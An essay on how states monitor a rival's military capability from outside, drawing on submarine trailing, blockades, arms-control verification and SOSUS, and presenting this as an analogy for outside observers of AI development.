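# Watching a Dangerous Capability from Outside: Fleets, Weapons Programmes and AI Development

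## What an outside observer can and cannot see

States often have to judge a rival's military capability without permission to inspect it. They follow ships, photograph bases and factories from orbit, intercept radio traffic, recruit informants and read whatever the rival publishes. They use these fragments to estimate what the rival has and what it could do with it. The same problem arises with artificial intelligence (AI), because companies build and test systems that no outsider can try.

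In August 2015, after North and South Korea had exchanged artillery fire across their border, senior officials from both sides met for talks in the truce village of Panmunjom. During the talks, a South Korean military official told reporters that more than 50 North Korean submarines, about 70 per cent of the fleet, were away from their bases, according to Yonhap's *50 N. Korean submarines away from base* (2015). South Korean and American ships and aircraft searched for them and found nothing. The submarines might have sailed as a show of force, or with orders to attack South Korean shipping if the crisis worsened, but "no one knows," a military spokesperson said, as quoted in The Diplomat's *North Korea Is Deploying Largest Submarine Fleet Since Korean War* (2015).

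### Four questions about a capability

An observer may want to know whether a capability exists, how large it is, how good it is, and what it is for. In 2015 South Korea knew that North Korea had a submarine fleet and had a fair idea of its size. The Diplomat put the fleet at about 70 boats: 20 of the Romeo class, which are diesel-electric and based on 1950s Soviet technology; 40 smaller Sang-O boats for landing special forces and laying mines; and about ten Yono midget submarines of 130 tons each.

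A judgement of a submarine's quality means little unless the observer says for what task, because a boat that would be hopeless in the open ocean may do very well in a shallow bay. Observers usually judged most of these boats obsolete, but in 2010 South Korea lost the warship *Cheonan* and 46 sailors, allegedly to a Yono, the smallest type in the fleet.

It remained unclear why the submarines had sailed, even after they began to return. The two governments reached an agreement on 25 August. *Seoul Eases Military Alert as Tension Abates* (Shin Hyon-hee, 2015) reported that by the next day nearly half of the missing submarines appeared to be back and Seoul had lowered its alert. VICE News reported several explanations. A defence analyst thought the North had wanted to put pressure on the South during the talks. Officials suggested that the submarines had returned because of an approaching typhoon,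 or because they can stay under water for only three days at a time, but neither suggestion explains why they had sailed in the first place.

Evidence that answers one of the four questions generally leaves the others open. A single missile test proves that the missile exists, and radio signals from the flight may show how well it performs, but the test does not show how many more are in storage. Analysts can count missile launchers in satellite photographs, but they cannot see how many warheads are inside each missile. To check the number of warheads, the United States and the Soviet Union included short-notice inspections in the 1991 START treaty, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons.

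Inferring purpose from quality is no safer. In early 2026 British and allied forces watched three Russian submarines day and night in an operation that lasted more than a month. Two of the three belonged to GUGI, Russia's directorate for deep-sea research. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Secretary No9 speech* (2026), Russia designed such vessels to survey undersea cables and pipelines in peacetime and to sabotage them in a conflict. The British and allied forces knew where the submarines were and roughly what they could do, but they had to infer whether a given visit was a survey or a rehearsal for sabotage, since the same equipment serves for both.

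A record of hostile intent also does not prove that a weapon exists. In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had continued its weapons of mass destruction programmes, partly because Saddam Hussein had used such weapons before and had obstructed inspectors. The forces that invaded the following year found no such programme (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026, *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*).

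### Monitoring, verification and inspection

Monitoring means collecting and interpreting evidence about what another party has or does, with or without that party's consent. Verification is narrower and means judging, from the results of monitoring, whether a party is keeping a specific agreement. Verification requires an agreement, but monitoring can continue without one. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, notes that no system can legally verify the compliance of a state that never joined the treaty.

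Whether an observer can identify a violation therefore depends heavily on the wording of the agreement. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited the United States and Russia to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each, but it contained no agreed definition of which warheads counted, and the limit applied only on 31 December 2012. Before that date neither country could have violated the limit, whatever the other's satellites photographed. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) also distinguishes between the analysts who refine the data and the political leaders who decide whether they show a breach. Some ambiguity nearly always remains after the analysis, so the leaders have to judge the risk as much as the facts.

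An outside observer cannot carry out on-site inspections, in which a team visits a place on the inspected party's territory for a limited time and examines it under rules set by a treaty. Even treaty inspectors can rarely go anywhere at any time. UNIDIR lists restrictions on their equipment, their measurements, the area they may enter and the length of their stay.

A state without such access still has its national technical means, which are its own satellites, sensors and listening posts, used without entering the watched state's territory. The phrase comes from the arms control treaties of the 1970s, and its vagueness suited both superpowers. According to a study published by SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the treaties define fairly obscure items in great detail but leave this central term undefined. UNIDIR adds that officials also use it as a euphemism for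 everything a state knows, including what it learns through espionage.

A state can make itself easier to observe without letting anyone in. Under START, each side had to open the roofs of its missile silos on request, for a set time, so that the other side's satellites could count what was inside. Without such an agreement, a state can keep the roofs closed, and the observer has to look for other evidence.

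### Signatures, proxies and the means of collection

A signature is an observable trace of an activity, such as sound, heat, radio emissions, debris or purchases. A submarine's machinery makes noise, and a missile launch produces a burst of heat that a satellite can detect. Some signatures are distinctive enough to reveal their source. Haigler (2012) notes that intercepted signals, together with other intelligence, can identify a particular military unit or type of equipment.

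A proxy is something an observer measures in place of the capability itself. The number of hulls in a fleet, for example, is a proxy for naval strength. An observer can count hulls from orbit, but a Yono midget submarine and a modern nuclear submarine each add one to the count. Every proxy rests on an assumption about how the measured thing relates to the capability, and if that assumption is wrong, an observer can misjudge the capability even with a perfect count.

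Intelligence services sort their sources into collection disciplines, with abbreviated names ending in "INT". The boundaries are untidy. Clark (2013), in *Perspectives on Intelligence Collection*, complains that some specialities within analysis have borrowed the suffix too. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *What is Intelligence?* counts six disciplines because it separates imagery from geospatial intelligence, but five are enough for this section.

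- Imagery (IMINT) covers photographs and radar pictures, mostly from satellites and aircraft. It shows the number, size and position of things in the open at the moment of the picture, and nothing under a roof.
- Signals intelligence (SIGINT) comes from intercepted communications, radar emissions and the data that a missile transmits during a test. It can expose plans as well as positions. A target that encrypts its messages or stays silent gives away much less.
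- Human sources (HUMINT) include secret agents, but also military attachés and others who collect quite openly. A person may know what a capability is for, which no photograph can show. People also lie, misunderstand, and pass on what they think the listener wants.
- Measurement and signature intelligence (MASINT) is the analysis of physical traces such as vibration, heat and radioactive particles. Seismographs can detect an underground nuclear explosion and help to tell it from an earthquake. They cannot show how many bombs the country has left, or what it means to do with them.
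- Open sources (OSINT) are whatever anyone may lawfully read, watch or buy, from newspapers to commercial databases. They are cheap and often surprisingly rich, though the watched party has had a say in much of what they contain.

Satellite imagery is easy to overread. A researcher found that a secret deep-sea submarine hardly ever appeared in satellite pictures of Olenya Guba, a Russian base on the Kola Peninsula, and concluded that it usually sits beneath specially built covered docks, according to The Insider's *Satellite imagery reveals suspected hideout for ultra-secret Losharik submersible*. An analyst who studied the Rybachiy base in Kamchatka in March 2026 saw none of the missile submarines that usually lie there. They might have been on patrol, or across the bay at the weapons-loading piers, of which he had no pictures, according to Geekweek's *Zaskakujący ruch na Kamczatce*.

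Combining disciplines helps because one is often strong where another is weak, and because a state that wants to hide something must hide it from several kinds of sensor at once. But the Congressional Research Service warns that additional data can complicate the picture if they are unreliable or contradict earlier data.

### Misses, false alarms and warning time

An observer can miss something that is there or raise a false alarm about something that is not. With a given sensor, reducing one error usually increases the other. A sonar operator who reports every faint contact will miss few submarines but send ships after many whales. Waiting for an unmistakable contact would prevent many of those false alarms but let some submarines through. Better sensors or independent evidence can reduce both errors. How far to trust a report also depends on how likely the thing reported was beforehand.

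Whether a report counts as a false alarm depends on which of the four questions it answers. The South Korean report that the submarines had left their bases was, as far as anyone knows, correct. Yonhap also presented the departure as a sign that the North was preparing for combat, and no attack followed. The North may never have intended to attack, or the agreement at Panmunjom may have averted an attack, which would mean the alarm was justified.

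Observers often miss a threat even when they have collected evidence of it. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968, American analysts had evidence of a Communist buildup in Vietnam, but they did not expect a major attack during the holiday and were surprised by its scale and timing. Langan Riekhof and Lin attribute this to the habit of dismissing signs of what one has already ruled out. Deliberate deception can also lead observers to misinterpret what they see. Observers could see Russia's troops before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but Russia disguised their purpose by making its preparations resemble a training exercise.

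A correct answer may still come too late. Warning time is the interval between detecting a development and the moment when it is too late to respond. That moment usually falls well before the capability is ready, because the response takes time of its own. If a rival will have a usable weapon at time *D*, the observer needs a period *R* to prepare a response, and detection comes at time *t*, then

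warning time = (*D* − *R*) − *t*.

Suppose a rival needs 24 months to build and deploy a new missile, and a defence against it takes ten. Work on the defence must begin by month 14 to finish in time. If ambiguous signs appear in month 8, the observer has six months to check them and decide. If the observer waits for proof, and it arrives in month 16, the defence will be two months late. The observer therefore has to weigh the risk of acting on a false alarm against the risk of confirming the threat too late.

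American officials applied this reasoning to arms control treaties in the 1970s. They called a treaty adequately verifiable if they were highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. Under this standard, small violations could go undetected, and significant ones could go undetected for a while if they were found in time. The standard also depends on someone being able and willing to respond. The Congressional Research Service records that many critics of the treaties of the 1970s and 1980s thought closer monitoring would not help, because the United States would do nothing about a Soviet violation even if it found one.

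In 2015, South Korea acted before it had proof. While the submarines were still missing, it strengthened its defences together with the United States and brought six of its fighter jets home early from an exercise in Alaska. It could undo most of this within days when the danger seemed to pass, but few responses to a new weapon are so easy to reverse.

### Terms for AI

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights by running data through the model and adjusting them repeatedly until its output improves. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models. It comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres, which are buildings full of computers with the electricity supply and cooling they need. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing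 capacity of a single H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. A developer may release a model by offering it as an online service or by publishing the weights so that others can run it themselves. An unreleased model is one that the developer uses or tests internally and outsiders cannot try.

Outside observers can use compute as a proxy for AI capability, since a data centre is much harder to hide than a file of weights, but many people who relied on it misjudged China. American export controls had reduced China's access to the most advanced chips, and outside observers assumed that competitive models required better hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek therefore shocked policymakers in Washington when it released its R1 model in 2025. Langan Riekhof and Lin explain that Chinese engineers had written software that got more out of the chips they had. Most AI researchers were not shocked,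 because they could follow China's progress as it happened through scientific papers, patents and commercial activity. On this account, American officials had not talked to those researchers often enough.

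## Close watch: following a fleet ship by ship

Close watch means keeping an observer in continuous contact with the target. A navy can do this by sending a ship to stay with a rival's ship. The watching crew can see or hear the target, so they need no proxy for its position. British crews kept close watch outside French harbours in the eighteenth century, and American and Soviet crews did so in mid-ocean during the Cold War.

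### Close and open blockade

In its wars with France between 1756 and 1815, Britain worried most about Brest, the French naval base at the western end of Brittany. A British fleet could wait just outside the port, or it could stay further off, often in an English harbour, and sail when news came. Sailors called both blockade, but the British historian Corbett (1911), in *Some Principles of Maritime Strategy*, called the first close blockade and the second open blockade. A close blockade is meant to keep the enemy in port, while an open blockade leaves the enemy a chance to come out and aims to force a battle before they can do any harm. Admiral Nelson used the open form at Toulon, on France's Mediterranean coast, and protested when people called it blockading at all.

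The choice between the two depends on what the commander wants the enemy to do, whereas close watch is only a way of keeping contact. But a fleet cannot hold an enemy in port without knowing as soon as the enemy tries to leave, so most arguments about close blockade also apply to close watch.

Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American naval officer and historian, argued in the 1890s that a defending fleet should be stationed directly outside the port from which most of the enemy's ships must sail, because once they had left for an unknown destination, the defender could only guess where to go. He cited the French attempt to invade Ireland in December 1796. Britain kept only a few frigates close to Brest, and its squadron of 15 battleships was more than 40 miles out to sea. A frigate captain saw the French leave port on 16 December and sent word at once, but the admiral did not learn of it until the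 22nd, the day after most of the expedition had reached the Irish coast. Easterly gales kept the troops from landing, and the British reserve did not leave Portsmouth until 3 January.

Mahan preferred the system that Earl St Vincent introduced when he took command in 1800. St Vincent kept at least 24 battleships off Brest. When the wind blew from the east, as the French needed to leave port, five of them anchored about ten miles from the harbour entrance. Frigates and small craft cruised closer in day and night, and three more battleships linked the five to the main fleet. The main fleet exchanged signals with the inshore ships on all but one of 121 days, and that day was foggy. Mahan did not think such a watch could stop every escape, but he thought it could keep the enemy from getting enough ships out at once to combine into a fleet dangerous to Britain.

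The watch had gaps, but the weather made them less harmful. The westerly gales that drove the British off their station also kept the French from sailing. If the British were quick, they could be back by the time the wind changed, before the French could use the gap.

Corbett called close blockade one of the weakest forms of war, meaning that it was exhausting, though he did not deny that it could work. Winter seas wore out ships and men. Even its keenest supporters reckoned that a fifth of the ships should always be refitting, and one authority in 1794 put the share at a quarter, with two complete sets of admirals to relieve each other. A blockade therefore tended to occupy a larger force than the one it watched. Admiral Howe, who commanded the Channel fleet in the 1790s, said that a gale might also scatter and damage the squadron, and that the enemy could then leave in good order.

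Corbett's deeper objection was that a close blockade is an attack that stops halfway. The fleet advances to the enemy's coast and then can only wait. The enemy, safe in harbour, chooses when to come out and so gains the advantage of surprise. Under sail, the watchers usually risked nothing worse than letting the enemy escape. By 1911, an enemy with steam engines could come out without waiting for the wind, and could surprise the watchers and sink them with mines or torpedoes.

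The two historians disagreed about 1796. Mahan thought the failure was close to ignominious and blamed the fleet's position. Corbett thought the arrangements had done all that anyone could ask. He argued that the frigates saw the French leave, that fog let the French slip past the battleships, and that the threat of interception had already delayed the venture until midwinter, when the weather ruined it. He also thought Britain had good reason at the time to want the French at sea, where it could beat them. Mahan has the better argument on the narrower question of watching. The frigates detected the departure the same day, but the news was useless for six days because the ships that could act on it were too far away to receive it. But Corbett was right that St Vincent's remedy suited a navy with ships to spare. Nelson had none to spare at Toulon, and Corbett gives that as a reason Nelson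 did not blockade the port closely.

Close blockade also gave the British some idea of how good the French crews were, as well as how many ships there were. British ships often came close enough to watch the French drilling in the harbours of Brest and Toulon, according to an essay on Trafalgar from the U.S. Naval Institute. The blockade weakened the fleet they were watching, because it kept the crews from training at sea.

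After naval exercises in 1888, three British admirals estimated that an effective blockade needed five battleships for every three inside the port, and two fast cruisers for every one. When a member of Parliament asked about these ratios in 1904, the Admiralty's spokesman replied that torpedo craft, including submarines, had made them obsolete (Hansard, 1904). Navies still wanted to stay close to an enemy's ships, but they could no longer safely do so by lying off a defended port.

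### The *Batfish* trail

By the 1970s, Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles were among the most important ships to follow. Those that Western navies called the Yankee class patrolled within missile range of the eastern half of the United States. In March 1978 the US Navy sent an attack submarine, USS *Batfish*, to find one and follow it through its whole patrol without being heard. The Navy kept the operation secret for more than twenty years. The *Batfish*'s captain, Thomas Evans, later described it in an interview in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Ten Years Ago, This Would Have Gotten Someone Into Trouble* (2009). A 2005 magazine article, republished by the American submarine museum USS Nautilus, gives a fuller account.

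The operation began when American spy satellites and Norwegian agents working with the CIA detected signs that a Yankee was about to leave its base on the Kola Peninsula, in the far north-west of Russia. *Batfish* left Charleston, South Carolina, on 2 March, according to Evans, although the 2005 article says Norfolk. The submarine towed a 1,100-foot line of underwater microphones. Evans searched a patrol zone in the Norwegian Sea, about 200 miles north of the Arctic Circle. Meanwhile, a chain of American microphones on the seabed picked up the Yankee as it rounded the northern tip of Norway.

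*Batfish* made contact on the afternoon of 17 March and followed the Yankee south for 51 hours and 350 nautical miles, then lost it in a severe storm on 19 March. The Navy sent a patrol aircraft from Iceland to search, and contact was intermittent the next day. Late on 21 March the Americans regained firm contact in the gap between Iceland and the Faroe Islands. *Batfish* then stayed with the Yankee for 44 days without a break, down into the Atlantic, through its patrol and back to the Norwegian Sea.

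Smithsonian Magazine's *Run Silent, Run Deep* gives the length of the trail as 50 days rather than 44, apparently because it counts from first contact to last, roughly 48 days, and rounds up. *Batfish* had about two days of contact before the storm, spent about two days searching, regained the target with the help of an aircraft, and then held it for 44 continuous days. She was therefore in contact for about 46 of the 48 days.

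Evans kept his submarine in what he called tactical control, near enough to hear the Yankee's machinery and propellers above the other noise in the sea but far enough behind that the Yankee could not hear him. Such a zone exists only if the follower is quieter or has better hearing than the target. As the target becomes quieter, the zone shrinks, and the follower has to come closer to keep contact. Beck, Willenson and Horrock (1985), in *The War Beneath the Seas*, reported that American naval experts already saw this happening, because the Soviet Union had made great progress in silencing its newer submarines.

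The trail showed the Yankee's route, its daily routine and a 19-day period on alert, none of which a count of submarines in port could have shown. The Yankee spent much of that period some 1,600 nautical miles from the American coast, slightly beyond the range of its missiles. *Batfish* could record this partly because the Yankee was easy to follow. The Yankee came to periscope depth twice a day on a fixed schedule, turned at predictable times to listen behind itself, and often used active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound that give away the sender's position. Evans had no doubt that Soviet captains would change these habits in a war.

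*Batfish* is also a favourable example. Her trail of a Yankee was the longest by an American submarine up to that time, and the Navy chose which reports to release. The 2005 article notes that other Soviet missile submarines entered the Atlantic and Pacific undetected, and that American crews sometimes lost the ones they followed. The Soviet Union eventually learned about the trailing from spies inside the US Navy. Smithsonian Magazine also quotes a former head of American naval intelligence, who believed that learning this had shaken Soviet confidence in a force meant to survive a nuclear attack.

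### Trawlers and tattletales

Soviet crews mostly did their close watching on the surface, in plain view. In the summer of 1955 American patrol aircraft made 27 sightings of trawlers in the Bering Sea, in waters the Soviet fishing fleet seldom used. Only one appeared to have nets in the water. The Soviet navy liked trawlers because they are steady in heavy seas and their insulated fish holds have room for electronic equipment, Winkler explains in *Russian Spy Ship Off Delaware Brings Back Cold War Memories*. By the 1960s these ships were a common sight off American submarine bases and missile ranges, and among the escorts of aircraft carriers.

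During the Vietnam War one of them, the *Gidrofon*, followed the American carriers that were bombing North Vietnam. Time magazine described its crew searching the carriers' floating rubbish for secret papers. The crew also listened to American radars and radios and reported on air operations to Hanoi. The *Gidrofon* flew the signals of a vessel doing underwater work, which gave it the right of way under international rules, and it used that right to push into American formations. The Americans assigned an old tug, the USS *Conserver*, to keep it away from the carriers. When the *Gidrofon* left for home, another trawler took its place at once.

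A watcher that stays close can also be deceived by its target. Winkler tells how the captain of the carrier *Ticonderoga* wanted to practise handling nuclear weapons without a Soviet trawler nearby. Sailors on one of his destroyers lowered a bedspring into the sea on ropes, pulled it up, and had a man in large earphones write notes on a clipboard. The trawler stayed with the destroyer for the next day, while the carrier left and finished its exercises.

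Soviet warships did the same work for a more dangerous purpose. American sailors called them tattletales. A ship firing missiles from beyond the horizon cannot see which distant vessel is the carrier, but a tattletale next to the carrier can report its position. An American naval writer in 1981, quoted in Rocky Mountain Navy's *Wargame SITREP 231106 N3 Ops* (2023), thought it safe to assume that the tattletales were guiding missiles as well as gathering intelligence. Some Soviet ships in the Mediterranean carried anti-ship missiles themselves, so they needed no guide and could have sunk the carriers before the carriers' aircraft took off.

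Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, then head of the US Navy, responded by sending small gunboats, on a trial basis, to follow the Soviet missile ships that were following his carriers. Time's *Trailing the Trailers* criticised the boats, which had only three-inch guns and rode badly at sea. Soviet sailors were followed too. According to Time, a signal officer on the cruiser *Dzerzhinsky* told a visiting journalist to expect an American destroyer that "always glues itself to us" near the Bosporus.

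### How many ships one target needs

A ship cannot stay on station all the time, because it has to travel there and back, and between voyages it needs repairs and its crew needs rest and training. If a ship spends *s* days with its target in every cycle of *c* days, it is on station for a share *f* = *s*/*c* of the time, so continuous contact with one target requires 1/*f* ships.

The *Batfish* voyage gives some idea of *f*. She was at sea for about 77 days and spent about 48 of them on the trail. If, for illustration, she then spent 67 days in port, the whole cycle would be 144 days, *f* would be one third, and the Navy would need three submarines to keep one on the trail. Corbett's figures for sailing ships off Brest were much better, since a squadron with a fifth of its ships refitting needs only five ships for every four on station. But those ships had a shorter trip, because Plymouth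 is about 120 miles from the approaches to Brest, while a submarine from Charleston must cross the Atlantic. A blockading squadron could also watch many ships at once by watching their shared port, whereas ships scattered across an ocean each need their own follower.

Beck and her co-authors counted 96 American attack submarines and 62 Soviet missile submarines in 1985. The table uses those totals and assumes three American submarines per target. The shares at sea are illustrative and do not describe actual deployments.

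| Soviet missile submarines at sea | American submarines needed | Compared with the 96 available |
|---|---|---|
| 21 (about a third) | 63 | 33 to spare |
| 31 (half) | 93 | 3 to spare |
| 43 (about 70 per cent) | 129 | 33 too few |
| 62 (all) | 186 | 90 too few |

On these assumptions the United States could have followed 32 missile submarines at a time if its attack submarines had done nothing else. But they had other work, including following some of the Soviet Union's roughly 280 attack submarines. The third row is the hardest case, a fleet that leaves port all at once, as North Korea's submarines reportedly did in 2015. The watching navy could postpone repairs and send out more of its own boats for a few weeks, but it would have fewer ready afterwards. It would also have to find each target as it left port, and having three submarines per target does not guarantee that, although it is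 enough to keep up a trail once one has begun.

Close watch was cheaper for the Soviet navy, which used trawlers. A carrier and its escorts move together, so one small ship could follow the whole group. Even if the navy needed three trawlers to keep one on station, three converted fishing boats cost very little compared with a carrier.

### Collisions and the agreement of 1972

Ships that stay close together for weeks sometimes hit each other. In October 1986 the American submarine *Augusta* was trailing a Soviet attack submarine in the North Atlantic when it reportedly collided with a Soviet missile submarine that its crew had not detected. The repairs cost $2.7 million. According to the article that USS Nautilus republished, unofficial estimates put the number of Cold War collisions involving nuclear submarines at 20 to 40. Many of them probably happened during trails. In 1983 a Soviet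 submarine became tangled in the microphone cable of an American frigate off South Carolina and had to surface.

On the surface, crews often steered close to each other on purpose. Soviet ships cut across the bows of carriers that were trying to launch aircraft or refuel. American destroyers responded by shouldering, which means moving into another ship's path to make it turn away. Winkler cites a 1972 study of 79 incidents over six years. Intelligence trawlers were involved in 32 of them. He suspects that there were far more such encounters, because captains did not report most of them.

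In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* was shielding a carrier in the Sea of Japan from a Soviet destroyer, the *Veskii*, which American histories long misidentified as the *Besslednyi* (Streifer and Sabitov, *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision*, 2020). In about two hours the *Veskii* came within 100 yards of the *Walker* fourteen times, and twice within 50 feet. Then the two ships scraped along each other's sides for about a minute. The next day a second Soviet destroyer struck the *Walker* and left a small hole in its hull above the waterline. Each government protested and blamed the other. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (2016), the American captain thought the second collision was deliberate because a Soviet signal accusing him of breaking the rules arrived within two minutes.

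The United States proposed talks on such incidents in March 1968, but the Soviet Union did not take up the offer for more than two years. On 9 November 1970 a Soviet destroyer passed in front of the British carrier *Ark Royal* in the Mediterranean to disrupt its flying. The carrier hit the destroyer and knocked seven Soviet sailors into the sea, and two of them died. The next day the Soviet Union agreed to talks. The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

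The agreement left close watch lawful and set rules for it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists the main ones. Surveillance ships must keep a safe distance and must not embarrass or endanger the ships they watch. Crews may not interfere with the other side's formations, simulate attacks on its ships or shine lights at their bridges, and they must use agreed signals when manoeuvring close by. Each navy reports incidents through its attaché in the other's capital, so it can complain to the other navy without first starting a public quarrel. Officers from both sides also meet every year to review what has happened.

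The agreement does not define a safe distance. The Soviet negotiators wanted fixed limits, while the Americans insisted on the ordinary rules for avoiding collisions. The Soviets gave way on the understanding that the two sides could return to the matter, but they never settled it. An article for the U.S. Naval Institute, written after Russian jets flew low over American warships in 2016 and 2017, argues that fixed distances might now make sense for aircraft. Radar and satellite navigation have made distances easy to measure, and modern sensors give ships and aircraft less reason to come close.

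In 1985 the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The agreement probably deserves some of the credit, though the end of the Vietnam War had also ended the long standoff between carriers and trawlers off the Vietnamese coast. Ships still shouldered each other at times. In June 2016 an American destroyer cut in front of a Russian frigate that, according to an American official, was trying to close in on a carrier in the Mediterranean. The agreement also could do little for submarines like *Augusta*, because a crew secretly following another submarine cannot signal to it.

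### Continuous location and the option to act

Close watch is expensive, but with it a navy knows where a particular ship is at every hour. Satellite photographs and counts of ships in port record only certain moments, so the observer has to guess what happens in between. When British and allied forces followed three Russian submarines in early 2026, they could not be sure what the crews intended, but they did not have to keep searching for the submarines.

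Continuous contact also lets the observer act at once. A warship beside its target gains warning time because its crew can see a missile launcher being readied, and its own weapons are already in range. During a crisis over Jordan in 1970, ships of the US Sixth Fleet followed Soviet vessels with orders to destroy their missiles before launch if fighting began, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Watching from this close also exposes the watcher to attack. In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the American and Soviet fleets shadowed each other in the eastern Mediterranean. The Soviet commander had no air cover, so he planned to disable the American carriers before they could launch their planes. A CIA study, *Outcomes of Hypothetical US-Soviet Naval Engagements During the 1973 Middle East Crisis*, judged the fleets so evenly matched that whichever struck first,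 with careful preparation, would probably have won the opening exchange. This is a harsher form of Corbett's point about surprise, because each fleet was both watcher and target. Goldstein and Zhukov's *A Tale of Two Fleets*, which uses Russian sources, concluded that the standoff was more dangerous than most people had realised.

According to The World's *The little-known US-Soviet confrontation during Yom Kippur War* (2012), the American commander, Admiral Murphy, said ten years later that if he had detected Soviet preparations for a strike, he would have had no time to consult Washington before acting. He would have had to decide from his ships' observations whether the Soviet crews were preparing to fire or only practising.

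## Distant watch: listening posts, satellites and choke points

Distant watch means observing a rival's forces from afar, usually at exits and bases. The watcher sometimes loses track of the rival's ships, but needs far fewer of its own and can keep them out of the rival's reach.

### The blockade of 1914 to 1918

By 1914, mines and submarines had made it too dangerous for British ships to lie off German ports as they once had off Brest. The Royal Navy instead guarded the two ways out of the North Sea, through the Strait of Dover and between Scotland and Norway. The German fleet could leave harbour unseen, but it had to pass through one of these choke points to reach the Atlantic.

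The British still wanted to know when the Germans had sailed, and relied increasingly on aircraft and intercepted radio messages to find out. Cote (2000), in *The Third Battle*, a history of American anti-submarine warfare, judges that this distant blockade worked almost as well as a close one. It contained Germany's surface fleet for the whole war. It did much less to stop submarines. In the year after February 1917, the Allies lost more than 5.5 million tons of merchant shipping, most of it to submarines.

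In the Second World War, the Allies also found German submarines through their radio transmissions. The submarines attacked convoys in groups, so a captain who sighted a convoy had to report it to headquarters, which told the others where to gather. Allied shore stations took bearings on these transmissions, and codebreakers read many of the messages. The Allies used the results to steer convoys away from the submarines, and later to send ships and aircraft after them. At the end of the war, the Germans introduced a transmitter that compressed a message into a very short burst, which made it hard to take a bearing. The US Navy expected the Soviet Union to copy German submarines and their methods, so it looked for a signal that submarines could not avoid giving off.

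### How SOSUS detected a submarine

It chose machinery noise as the signature, because that noise can travel far in deep water. Sound slows as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises. It bends towards the layer where it travels slowest, so low-frequency noise can stay in that layer for thousands of miles without losing energy at the surface or the seabed. Two American scientists, Maurice Ewing and Lamar Worzel, tested this by exploding four pounds of TNT about 4,000 feet down. They reported in 1948 that such a signal would probably carry 10,000 miles.

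According to DOSITS's *The Cold War*, a history on an educational website about underwater sound, the physicist Frederick Hunt argued around 1950 that the Navy could use this sound channel to detect submarines hundreds of miles away. In January 1952 engineers laid a full-size prototype off the island of Eleuthera in the Bahamas, with 40 hydrophones, or underwater microphones, along a 1,000-foot line and a cable to a station on shore. After the prototype detected an American submarine in tests, the Navy ordered similar arrays for the whole East Coast, then for the West Coast and Hawaii. It named the network the Sound Surveillance System, or SOSUS.

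The arrays had to be long to show where a sound came from. A sound from straight ahead reaches every hydrophone at once, while a sound from one side reaches them in turn. By adding the signals together with suitable delays, equipment on shore could strengthen the sound from one direction and weaken the rest. The width of the beam that results, in radians, is roughly

beam width ≈ wavelength / length of the array.

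A 50-hertz tone has a wavelength of about 30 metres in seawater, roughly a tenth of the array's length of 1,000 feet (305 metres). The beam is therefore about a tenth of a radian wide, or six degrees. At 300 nautical miles, it covers a strip of sea 30 nautical miles across.

The sea is noisy in every direction, so a narrow beam was not enough. Most background noise and the noise of water rushing over a hull are spread over many frequencies. But pumps, generators and gears turn at steady speeds, and each produces a tone at a steady frequency. Operators separated these tones from the background by narrowband analysis, in which they passed the sound through many filters, each admitting only a narrow range of frequencies, and averaged each filter's output over time. The equipment was adapted from a device for studying speech.

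Suppose an array receives noise spread evenly over 100 hertz and a tone with a hundredth of the noise's power. The tone is lost when the whole band is measured at once. A filter a tenth of a hertz wide can admit all of the tone but only a thousandth of the noise, making the tone ten times as strong as the remaining noise. Cote reports that arrays detected ships at about 100 miles in early tests without this technique. The same arrays could sometimes detect a submarine on the other side of an ocean when they used it. In 1961 arrays on the East Coast followed an American missile submarine, the *George Washington*, all the way to Britain. In July 1962 an array off Barbados detected a Soviet nuclear submarine as it passed between Greenland and Britain.

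The tones also helped operators tell one kind of vessel from another. A propeller produces a tone at the rate its blades turn, and in the first Soviet nuclear submarines the ratio between this tone and the turbines' tone was fairly constant. But operators could recognise a class only if they already knew its tones. American submarines collected many of the reference recordings by following Soviet submarines at short range, so the distant watch depended partly on surveillance from close up.

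A single bearing shows direction but not distance. If two arrays detect the same submarine, it should be near the point where their bearings cross. Suppose both arrays have the beam in the example above, each is 300 nautical miles from the target, and their bearings cross at right angles. The beams then overlap in an area about 30 nautical miles on each side, or 900 square nautical miles. If the bearings cross at a shallow angle, the area is much longer. The Navy could use SOSUS to place a submarine somewhere in such an area, but needed other means to find it.

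### Cueing and choke points

Cueing means using a coarse sensor that covers a wide area to decide where to use a precise one that covers a small area. SOSUS operators passed the search area to a patrol aircraft, whose crew dropped sonobuoys, small floating hydrophones that transmit what they pick up by radio. The crew used these to narrow down the submarine's position, then tried to confirm it with an instrument that detects the slight disturbance a steel hull makes in the earth's magnetic field.

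The middle step, locating the submarine, was the hard one. The sonobuoys of the late 1950s could detect a submarine tens or hundreds of miles away but could not show its direction, so search crews often knew a submarine was there but couldn't find it. A diesel submarine makes most of its noise while running its engines to recharge its batteries, and it could finish recharging before the search crew located it. Nuclear submarines were easier to locate because their machinery never stopped. Later sonobuoys showed direction, which solved much of the problem.

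SOSUS also produced a fairly high number of false alarms, and aircraft spent a good deal of time chasing merchant ships and marine life. Early operators did not recognise the calls of blue and fin whales and attributed them to a "Jezebel Monster", named after the project's code name.

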